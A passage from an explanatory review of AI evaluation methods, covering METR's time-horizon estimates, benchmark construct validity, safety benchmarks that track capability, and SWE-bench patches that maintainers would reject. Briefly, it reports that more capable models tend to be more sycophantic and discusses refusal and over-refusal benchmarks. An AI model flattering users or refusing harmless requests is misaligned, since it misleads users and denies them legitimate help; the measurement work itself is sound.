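This happens because models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability. A failure reduces L by 6.9 if the curve gave the model a 99.9% chance of success, but by only 3.0 if it gave 95%. The best fit is therefore a shallower curve, which gives these failures a higher probability but also moves the 50% point toward longer tasks. Removing the failures raised the slope from about 0.6 to above 0.9 and almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. So about three of the twelve hours in the published figure came from failures on tasks that take people less than 15 minutes.

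The problem grows as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described version 1.1 as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

### Other curves and other tasks

In its March note, METR also tried alternatives to its standard curve. One gives all models the same slope, and another caps the predicted success rate at 99.5% to allow for careless errors. Others approach 100% more slowly or follow the average success rate without a fixed formula. For Opus 4.6, the choice of curve changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon, as expected if the standard curve is too shallow.

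METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting each model's results on it. The version with the same slope for all models predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model mostly adds noise. Nguyen and Fithian also found that the shared-slope version predicted better on almost all of their measures. METR's figures imply that this version gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. By the usual standard of predicting unseen results, that figure has better support than the published 12 hours, but the comparison averages over all models and doesn't test the Opus 4.6 estimate separately.

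The choice of tasks matters even more. About 15% of the suite's tasks are public, so developers could have trained models on them, by accident or on purpose. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The drop comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, five of which are in METR's suite. Opus 4.6 passed four of these five far more often than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. The success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one, which involves training a small chatbot, and from 25% to 86% on another. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised these. The results may well be genuine, since Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimisation tasks, but a few tasks of one type still added almost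 five hours to its horizon.

### Errors in the human times

The bootstrap treats every human time as exact. METR estimated the errors in these times from tasks that several people had completed and from tasks that had both an expert estimate and measured times. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four. A task estimated to take eight hours could therefore be a two-hour task.

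These errors bias the horizon estimates. The tasks with the longest recorded times include many whose times are too high, because an overestimate moves a task up the list. A strong model that passes them appears to have managed longer tasks than it really has, which raises its 50% horizon. Some long tasks have recorded times that are too short, so a model that fails them appears to be failing short tasks, which lowers its 80% horizon.

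METR used two methods to estimate the size of the effect. It first treated every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. The second method, called SIMEX (for "simulate and extrapolate"), deliberately makes the data worse. METR multiplied the human times by extra random errors, calculated the horizons again, and repeated this 200 times for each amount of added noise. It then fitted a trend:

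horizon with added noise / original horizon = exp(kλ)

Here λ (lambda) is the amount of added noise, where 1 equals the amount already in the data, and k is the strength of the effect. Setting λ to −1 gives an estimate of the horizon without noise. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes.

That figure is very uncertain. METR can observe what happens when it adds noise, but it has to assume that the same trend holds when noise is removed. In its simulations, adding as much noise as the data already contained sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. METR can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere between 0% and 60%.

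The table shows how the main choices affect the estimates for Opus 4.6. The values marked "about" follow from percentages in METR's note.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Published method | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 36 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 51 min |
| Noise correction | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
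| Same slope and noise correction | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Private tasks and noise correction | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

All the 50% horizons lie within METR's published interval of 5 to 66 hours, so none of them contradicts its result. But they are all below 12 hours, which suggests the published estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. The noise correction also brings the estimates from the different curves closer together, reducing the gap between the standard curve and the one with a shared slope from more than three and a half hours to 13 minutes.

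METR's recorded times may instead be too short, because they leave out people who failed a task, often because they gave up or ran out of time. Most of METR's longer tasks come from a collection called HCAST. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, most attempts effectively stopped after eight hours, so a task that takes people anywhere from one to a hundred hours would get about the same recorded time as one that takes from one to ten. METR replies in its January note that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, but agrees that counting failures would make the recorded times longer. When ErnestScribbler (2026) counted the failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

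The HCAST contributor is more worried about the expert estimates. Nobody completed the contributor's own task under METR's timed conditions, and METR's data lists 18 hours for the easy version but 10 for the hard one. METR also paid more for longer tasks, both to contributors and to the people who tried out their tasks. The contributor reported the hours honestly but points out that others had a reason to exaggerate.

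### How many tasks decide a horizon?

Critics of the first suite counted only 14 tasks that took people one to four hours, the range where most of the leading 2025 models' horizons fell. Passing one or two more of these tasks could noticeably raise a model's horizon. HCAST's task descriptions were also public, so a developer could train on similar problems without seeing the actual tasks.

METR's researchers have largely accepted that the sample is small. One of them replied to the HCAST contributor that good tasks are very expensive and that METR had made about as few as it could while keeping the errors acceptable. By then METR had spent more than $150,000 on timing people. The January note says the small number of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem.

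The reply also shows why a critic can't simply restrict the analysis to the best tasks. The contributor had repeated it with only the fully private HCAST tasks, 32 of the 170 in the first suite. The smaller sample makes the error about √(170/32), or 2.3, times as large. Models older than GPT-4 fail all of these tasks, so the trend covers two years instead of six, which triples the error in its slope. Together, these changes make the error almost seven times as large, too large for the analysis to confirm or refute the original trend.

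Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five of them. With horizons now above eight hours, the results for the strongest models depend mainly on tasks whose lengths somebody estimated. (How the horizons changed when METR moved to this version is a matter for a later section.)

METR's main defence is that the trend over many models is much more reliable than the horizon of any one model. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler's calculations support this. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifts horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The HCAST contributor was also surprised to find that dropping all the tasks with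 estimated times barely changed the trend.

This defence fails if the error grows with the length of the task. Suppose horizons appear to rise from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings, or one every four months. If the recorded times of the longest tasks are twice what they should be, the real rise is from 1 hour to 8 hours, which is three doublings, or about one every five months. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has raised this possibility because most long tasks have no measured times. An error could also arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and has asked METR for more data.

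### How METR interprets a horizon

The first suite put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, but METR's January note says that its author has no idea whether the true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because both attempt the same tasks and share part of the error. Even so, METR thinks it makes little sense to ask whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

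The human times also depend on conventions. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would make them about 25% longer, and timing top engineers would make them shorter. People who know a project well can work much faster than METR's testers, who see each task for the first time, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Each task also has to be a single piece of work that is hard to divide, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

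METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve as the 50% horizon, so a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon because its curve has become shallower. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It estimates that these would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no errors. If even 2% of the tasks had a broken grader, no model could pass more than 98%, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

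A horizon also doesn't apply to every kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. OpenAI's own research projects also seem harder than METR's tasks. The curve for Opus 4.6 predicts about 70% success on three-hour tasks, while *Research acceleration* (2026), from OpenAI, estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks requiring two to four hours of human work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such figures that METR's horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

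METR has begun to extend the scale. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new results on the abilities that matter for AI research and development. The new suite adds more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker where success requires judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

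Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that task difficulty will keep rising steadily with human time beyond 30 hours, and the curve could have another flat stretch like the one between 2 and 30 minutes. It's also less clear what a very long horizon would mean. People usually work with colleagues and a manager on projects that take months, while every task in version 1.1 is for one person working alone. In its January note, METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project if it got the same feedback from a manager, or whether it could do the whole project independently. METR says there is no right answer, because none of its tasks involves going back and forth with a person.

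## Whether tests of the same thing agree

METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index largely agree about which models are strongest, although the first is based on how long tasks take people and the second on benchmark scores. Agreement between different tests of the same construct is evidence of convergent validity. Tests of different constructs should agree less, which psychologists call discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) explains why both matter. If two mathematics benchmarks agree with each other no more than either agrees with a geography quiz, their scores give no reason to think models have a separate mathematical ability.

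### Several traits and several methods

Two tests may agree only because they share a method. A model that is good at eliminating wrong options will do well on multiple-choice tests in any subject. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations into one table. In psychology, the methods might be ratings by parents, peers and teachers (Lancaster University, *Multitrait-multimethod matrix*). The table below gives invented figures for language models tested on reasoning and honesty, each with a multiple-choice test and a test where another language model judges free replies.

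| | Reasoning, choice | Honesty, choice | Reasoning, judged | Honesty, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Honesty, choice | 0.35 | (0.85) | | |
| Reasoning, judged | 0.70 | 0.20 | (0.88) | |
| Honesty, judged | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.30 | (0.82) |

The two reasoning tests correlate at 0.70 despite their different formats, and the two honesty tests correlate at 0.65. The two multiple-choice tests, which share a format but are meant to measure different traits, correlate at only 0.35. If the 0.70 and the 0.35 were swapped, the multiple-choice reasoning test would correlate more strongly with the multiple-choice honesty test than with the other reasoning test, and we would suspect that it mostly measured skill at multiple choice.

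The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which limit how high the other figures can be. The expected correlation between two tests is the correlation between the traits they measure multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Two tests of the same trait, each with a reliability of 0.5, would therefore correlate at only about 0.5. A weak correlation is good evidence that two tests measure different traits only if both tests are reliable.

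Most papers that introduce benchmarks don't compare them with other benchmarks of something similar. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 such papers from leading conferences up to 2024. About 35% made this comparison, 53% gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what its developers intended, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper often disagreed. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

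### Fifty-six benchmarks and fifty-three models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted Campbell and Fiske's design to AI. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. Psychologists normally compare a new test with an established one, but hardly any AI benchmark has been validated this way, so they compared whole groups of benchmarks instead. They sorted the 56 benchmarks into four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal. This took some judgement because developers often describe their aims loosely. For example, a benchmark for "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety dataset" both went into a group called safety detection.

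Eight benchmarks were dropped before the rest were compared. On four of them, the best model barely outscored the median one. On the other four, the rankings depended too much on whether models followed the required answer format. In one of these, bAbI, models were told to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two, such as "west north" for a route. Forty-seven of the models got all 52 wrong.

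For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between the model rankings, which is 1 when the orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They made a finer comparison for each pair of the 37 benchmarks with pass-or-fail items. They fitted the Rasch model twice, once with a single ability per language model for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each benchmark, and then predicted results left out of the fit. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. If one ability is enough, using two should hardly improve the AUC.

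| Benchmarks in each pair | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

The benchmarks barely separate reasoning from knowledge. Using two abilities instead of one helps less for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks. For every capability concept except summarization, the rank correlations also show little separation. The intervals around the gains are very narrow, but they reflect only the choice of items, so a different set of models or benchmarks could change the gains by more than the intervals suggest.

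Reasoning and knowledge could still be different abilities. The models that Desai and colleagues tested ranged from half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 685 billion, and such large overall differences can hide smaller ones. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability with a variance of 100, an ability specific to reasoning or to knowledge with a variance of 9, and noise with a variance of 16. Two reasoning tests share the general and the specific ability, so their correlation is 109/125, or 0.87. A reasoning test and a knowledge test share only the general ability, so their correlation is 100/125, or 0.80. Among closely matched models, where the general variance is only 9, these correlations fall to 0.53 and 0.26. The specific abilities vary as much as before, but the wider gap between the correlations makes them much easier to detect. Desai and colleagues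 acknowledge that they didn't remove the general dimension, and suggest that future studies do so.

### Bad tests or a broad concept?

Safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models differently. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many of the correlations between rankings were close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues don't take this as evidence that the tests are badly made, because many safety concepts may have several parts.

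Refusal is a good example. Some benchmarks in this group consist of plainly harmful requests, some use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training, and one has multiple-choice questions. A developer could train a model to turn down direct requests without making it any better at recognising disguised ones. The benchmarks could then rank models differently even if each was a good test of one part of refusal. Bean and colleagues found that 61% of the benchmarks they reviewed tested composite concepts, and that 48% of the definitions developers gave were contested. If a concept is an index, or formative measure, its parts needn't correlate at all.

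If the parts of refusal are unrelated, as this defence assumes, a good score on direct requests is no evidence about jailbreaks, and a developer who reports it simply as "refusal" is claiming too much. An evaluator can check whether the defence applies by comparing narrower tests. Two sets of direct harmful requests, in the same format and with the same judge, should rank models similarly. If they don't, and each set gives stable results when repeated, at least one of them is measuring something its makers didn't intend.

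Refusal and over-refusal, which is turning down harmless requests, are the clearest example of two distinct concepts. A model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal score, so researchers created over-refusal benchmarks to detect this. Desai and colleagues found that models that do better on one tend to do worse on the other, and that no other pair of concepts gains as much from being treated as separate abilities.

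Such an inverse relationship could still come from a single tendency, caution. In the Rasch model, more ability always means more passes, so one ability can't raise refusal scores while lowering over-refusal scores. Two abilities will therefore predict the scores much better than one, even if caution explains everything, unless the evaluator first reverses one set of scores, as Desai and colleagues did when they compared privacy benchmarks with capability benchmarks. The result shows that neither score can replace the other, but showing that there are two properties would require AI models that differ in more than caution. For example, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones is better at telling them apart than a model that refuses 90% and 50%, though both get the same refusal score.

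### When the format matters more than the concept

Desai and colleagues also tested whether benchmarks agree because they share a format. For the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they estimated how strongly a shared concept and a shared format each predicted the correlation between two benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they classified format only by whether a language model was the judge, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

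Judges may be part of the reason, because a judge that tends to reward long or polite replies will favour models that write them on every benchmark that uses it. But format and concept also overlap, because refusal tests often need a judge and reasoning tests usually don't. Campbell and Fiske avoided this problem by measuring every trait with every method, whereas Desai and colleagues had to use existing benchmarks. The benchmark that best separates format from concept is a multiple-choice test of refusal. Its ranking of models was closer to those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those of refusal benchmarks with a judge.

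Similarly, gender and race bias tests from the same benchmark agreed more closely with each other than gender bias tests from different benchmarks did. If gender bias is a single property, the gender tests should have agreed best with each other.

BBQ, the best known of these benchmarks, may measure reasoning more than bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that this can't be determined from the passage. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype or reasoning badly. On average, BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 stronger than its correlation with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

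Desai and colleagues had good reason to suspect BBQ in advance, because an earlier study of different results had also linked it to reasoning. Their evidence against DecodingTrust's fairness test, which has models predict people's incomes, is weaker. The test seemed closer to knowledge than to bias, by 0.14, but they chose to examine it after seeing its high correlations with knowledge benchmarks in the same data. Both comparisons also depend on the other bias benchmarks, which agree so poorly with each other that almost any test with a consistent relationship to capability would seem not to belong with them.

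### Safety scores that follow general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) had already examined the link between safety scores and capability. They gave 26 chat models a capability score based on twelve benchmarks. The score was the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models, and it accounted for 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models on each safety benchmark and compared each ranking with the ranking by capability.

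The correlation with capability was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral considerations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether they repeat common misconceptions. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so these two safety benchmarks were no more distinct from capability than the capability benchmarks were from each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely followed capability. A company could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model and present the improvement as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

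By contrast, scores for resistance to sycophancy (repeating a user's preferred answer) had a correlation of −0.67 with capability, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. On BBQ, the correlation with capability was 0.77 for questions whose answer was in the passage and −0.37 for the rest. Desai and colleagues' BBQ accuracy averages both kinds of question, which may help to explain its link with reasoning.

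The choice of metric can have the same effect as the choice of questions. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The first model scores 0.09 and the second 0.24, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that calibration had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy across their chat models when they used the Brier score, but only 0.20 when they used a metric that isolates calibration.

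Two different properties can improve together, so Ren and colleagues are too quick to take a high correlation to mean that a benchmark probably measures capability and not a distinct safety property. If developers make each new model both more knowledgeable and more honest, tests of knowledge and honesty will agree across models even if each test measures its own property perfectly. A negative correlation doesn't show that a test measures something distinct either. The correlation was −0.875 for a benchmark of dangerous biological knowledge, because the benchmark is a knowledge test on which more correct answers mean a lower safety score.

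Their practical advice is sounder. If a safety property reliably improves as models become more capable, researchers can spend their time on problems that don't go away by themselves. The advice applies whether the test measures capability or something that rises with it, as long as the trend continues.

Desai and colleagues extended this work from one capability score to comparisons among many concepts, and from whole benchmarks to single items. They reached the same conclusion about ethics benchmarks. When they paired an ethics benchmark with a capability benchmark, treating the two as measures of separate abilities gave an average gain of 0.012, the same as for two capability benchmarks.

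### One factor behind many scores

Factor analysis is a method for finding a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many tests. In the simplest case, there is one factor, and each score is that factor multiplied by a number called the test's loading, plus an error specific to that test. If the factor and all the scores have the same variance, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, if tests A, B and C have correlations of 0.72 (A with B), 0.63 (A with C) and 0.56 (B with C), loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 reproduce all three. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, which is 81% for A and 49% for C. Principal component analysis, which Ren and colleagues used, is similar but has no separate error term for each test.

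Psychologists call the main factor behind people's scores on cognitive tests the general factor. According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), it typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in those scores. The share is usually higher for language models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks.

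This doesn't mean that language models have more general intelligence than people. If people aged from five to twenty-five were tested on vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed, all three scores would correlate because the older ones would mostly do better at everything. That wouldn't show that a single ability produces all three. Krakauer points out that samples mixing early and later language models have the same problem.

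Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. Across four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length. These later models might be more specialised, but the 64% figure comes from four models, and Krakauer accepts that he can't confirm a second factor with so few. Several of the benchmarks were also becoming too easy by then, which weakens correlations because the best models' scores bunch together near the top. The 75% found among 156 models suggests that the general factor is still strong.

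### Is the general factor just model size?

Kearns tested whether the factor merely reflects model size, using public leaderboard data for 4,395 language models on 19 sets of problems, including logic puzzles, sarcasm detection and keeping track of objects as they are shuffled. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that all the factors together explained. The number of parameters accounted for 47% of the differences between models on this factor.

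Most of the correlation between problem sets remains after accounting for model size. Kearns predicted each score from the number of parameters alone and correlated the prediction errors, which lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. However, the number of parameters is an incomplete measure of scale, because models of the same size can learn from very different amounts of text.

Kearns then built a structured capabilities model, which includes size in the factor analysis. It converts scores to a logistic scale, as in item response theory, and gives each language model several capabilities. Each capability depends partly on the language model's size and partly on how it differs from what is normal for that size. The capabilities determine the scores, apart from an error specific to each problem set. In this analysis, three factors replaced the dominant one, with 41%, 36% and 14%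 of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that size created the illusion of a general factor.

The results don't support this conclusion. Kearns also ran the analysis on the logistic scale without including size and again found three factors, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the dominant factor broke up because of the change of scale. All three factors in the structured model are also still clearly related to size. The shares are partly a matter of convention, because mixtures of the factors usually fit the data equally well.

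General ability could be real even if it matched model size perfectly, just as strength is real even though people with more muscle are usually stronger. Size may be one of the causes of general ability in language models. Kearns warns that the analysis can't establish causes, because nobody changed a model's size while holding everything else fixed.

Prediction is a more direct test of the structured model. Kearns left out one problem set at a time and estimated each language model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the 80% of models with the lowest scores on the missing set to work out how those scores depended on the capabilities, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The structured model's average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a rival method based on principal components and 3.561 for size alone. The structured model did better than the rival on 12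 of the 19 sets, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the total improvement came from a single set, on working out when events happened. Kearns therefore showed that several capabilities predict scores much better than size does, but not that the structured model is the best way to estimate those capabilities. A model that describes the structure of scores well may not predict them best, and the two kinds of test also disagreed in *One Capability or Many?* (2026).

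The shared test format could also explain part of the factor in Kearns's data. Every problem was multiple choice, and the leaderboard's software counted the option with the highest probability as the language model's answer. Skill at this format could raise all 19 scores together, and controlling for model size would not remove that effect. Giving the same models the same problems as free-response questions would show how much of the factor depends on the format.

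Shared training data are harder to rule out as an explanation for correlated scores. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of Internet text, so their scores on different benchmarks may rise together because the same text helps with many of them. To separate this from a general ability, researchers could train models of the same size on different collections and test them on problems that none of the collections cover. If the models that did best at logic also did best at sarcasm and tracking objects, overlap between the training text and the benchmarks could not be the whole explanation.

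## Whether scores predict performance outside the test

Two benchmarks may agree only because the same training text helps with both. A more demanding check on an ability estimate is whether it predicts results that were not used to produce it, which psychologists call predictive validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) applies the term to AI agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. A benchmark for agents has predictive validity if its scores predict how well agents perform in real use.

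Realists and instrumentalists both need scores to predict performance outside the test. If those predictions failed repeatedly, realists would have to doubt that the test measures the intended ability, and instrumentalists would have no use for the score.

### Predicting one benchmark from the others

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu examined whether benchmarks of economically useful work measure something that other benchmarks miss. The data come from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, which runs every model with the same harness. In July 2026, 421 configurations (each a model at one setting of reasoning effort) had enough scores to include. The study used twelve benchmarks, four of them economic: GDPval, which has tasks from paid professional work; Terminal-Bench, which has command-line tasks; and two tests from the τ-Bench (tau-bench) family, in which an agent deals with a simulated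 user. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve.

Zhu fixed four hypotheses, with numerical thresholds, before analysing the scores:

1. One factor accounts for more than half of the variation that the benchmarks share. It accounted for 74.5%.
2. This factor follows release date, and removing the effect of date lowers its share by at least 15 points. Date explained about half of the differences between models on the factor, but the share fell by only 14.9 points. The 95% interval, from −5.3 to 32.7, is too wide to show whether it fell at all.
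3. With the effect of date removed, the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. They didn't.
4. Several factors predict economic scores better than a single index. They did, with the method that predicted best.

The last two results seem to conflict. For the third hypothesis, Zhu decided how many factors the data support by comparing them with random data of the same size. Each of the twelve benchmarks has a variance of 1 after standardising, for a total of 12. The strongest pattern across the benchmarks accounts for 9.53 of that total, and the second strongest for 0.91. In random data, the second value can easily reach 1.57, so 0.91 is too small to count as a second factor.

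For the fourth hypothesis, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, always for models left out of the fit. One version used the average of the eleven scores and the other used three factors. Guessing the hidden benchmark's mean score for every model would give a squared error of about 1. The error was about 0.23 with the average of the eleven scores and about 0.19 with the three factors, a difference of 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055).

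Both results can hold because a pattern can be too small to pass the factor rule and still improve predictions. Suppose two models have the same average score, but one is slightly better at long tasks with tools and the other at factual questions. If many models differ in this way, a forecaster who accounts for it will make slightly better predictions, even though the pattern is no larger than chance could produce in 96 models. Three factors also predicted seven of the other eight benchmarks better than a single index did, so the improvement isn't specific to economic work. A single index therefore misses some information about nearly every benchmark, but this doesn't show that models have a separate economic ability.

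The fourth result depends on the prediction method. It comes from ridge regression, which adds up weighted scores and penalises large weights. Methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by a series of cut-offs, gave the opposite result. Zhu relies on ridge regression because the trees predicted economic scores worse from either input, but the original plan didn't name a method. The eleven remaining benchmarks always included the other three economic ones. Zhu didn't hide all four at once, which would show whether academic tests alone predict economic scores.

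Much of the predictive success comes from newer models being better at almost everything, which also makes the ECI's correlation with time horizon harder to interpret. A forecast based only on release timing and model scale explained 46% of the variation in economic scores, compared with 77% for the single index. The part of the prediction that comes from release date doesn't help a buyer choose between two models released in the same month.

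Benchmarks can also predict one another well while sharing a flaw. Caban describes a study that compared simulated users with real ones in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the original τ-Bench's retail tasks. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model simulated the user. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' success rates on hard tasks and overestimated them on moderately difficult ones. Comparing two benchmarks that both use simulated users would not reveal these errors.

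### Code that passes tests and code that reviewers accept

SWE-bench Verified consists of problems that people reported in open-source software projects. As Epoch AI describes it, a model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. Software then runs two sets of tests, one to check that the patch fixes the problem and one to check that it doesn't break what already worked. In a real project, a maintainer reads the patch and decides whether to merge it into the code. METR has compared the two standards twice.

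METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks from two large projects that took the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, with a 95% interval from 19% to 57%. Its time horizon was about an hour, which implies a success rate a little below 50% on tasks of this length. METR's time horizon measure therefore predicted success on unfamiliar tasks reasonably well when success meant passing automatic tests.

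METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Only four of these had passed the tests, so the result is weak evidence about how often patches that pass are acceptable. Even if half were, a sample of four would contain no acceptable patches one time in 16. The reasons for rejection are more informative. All four patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of the four acceptable, about a third of the time the original work took.

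METR published its larger and more recent comparison, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, in March 2026 (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code). METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by five AI models. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they weren't told who had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so they sometimes reject good work. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still 24.2 percentage points below the models' automatic scores on average (standard error 2.7).

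The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on 47 human-written patches. METR's figures imply that the models passed the automatic tests about 58% of the time and that maintainers would have accepted about 23% of their attempts, or 33% after the adjustment. With so small a sample, the true acceptance rate for human patches could be as low as 55%, which would put the models' adjusted rate at about 42%, 16 points below their test pass rate. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automatic tests. It checked this on 27 problems and found one exception, but it hadn't chosen those problems at random. If the tests reject more good patches than the check suggests, the gap is smaller.

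The gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. Subtracting a fixed number of points from benchmark scores would therefore predict performance badly in at least one project.

METR also converted the results into time horizons:

| Model | 50% horizon, automatic tests | 50% horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
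| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

The two measures also rank models differently. GPT-5 has the second-longest horizon when automatic tests judge its work, but ties for the shortest when maintainers do. METR warns that these horizons are less stable than its usual ones, because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrower range of lengths and estimating a 50% horizon from them requires extrapolating beyond the data. METR is confident only that automatic tests give much longer horizons than maintainers' decisions do. Acceptance by maintainers also seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores, but this difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR looked only at models that had been the best at their release.

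Most users want to get work done faster, and a model that writes acceptable code may not help them do that. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models do speed developers up, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to make that work faster. The measured speed-up is therefore probably too low.

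### A trial in a biology laboratory

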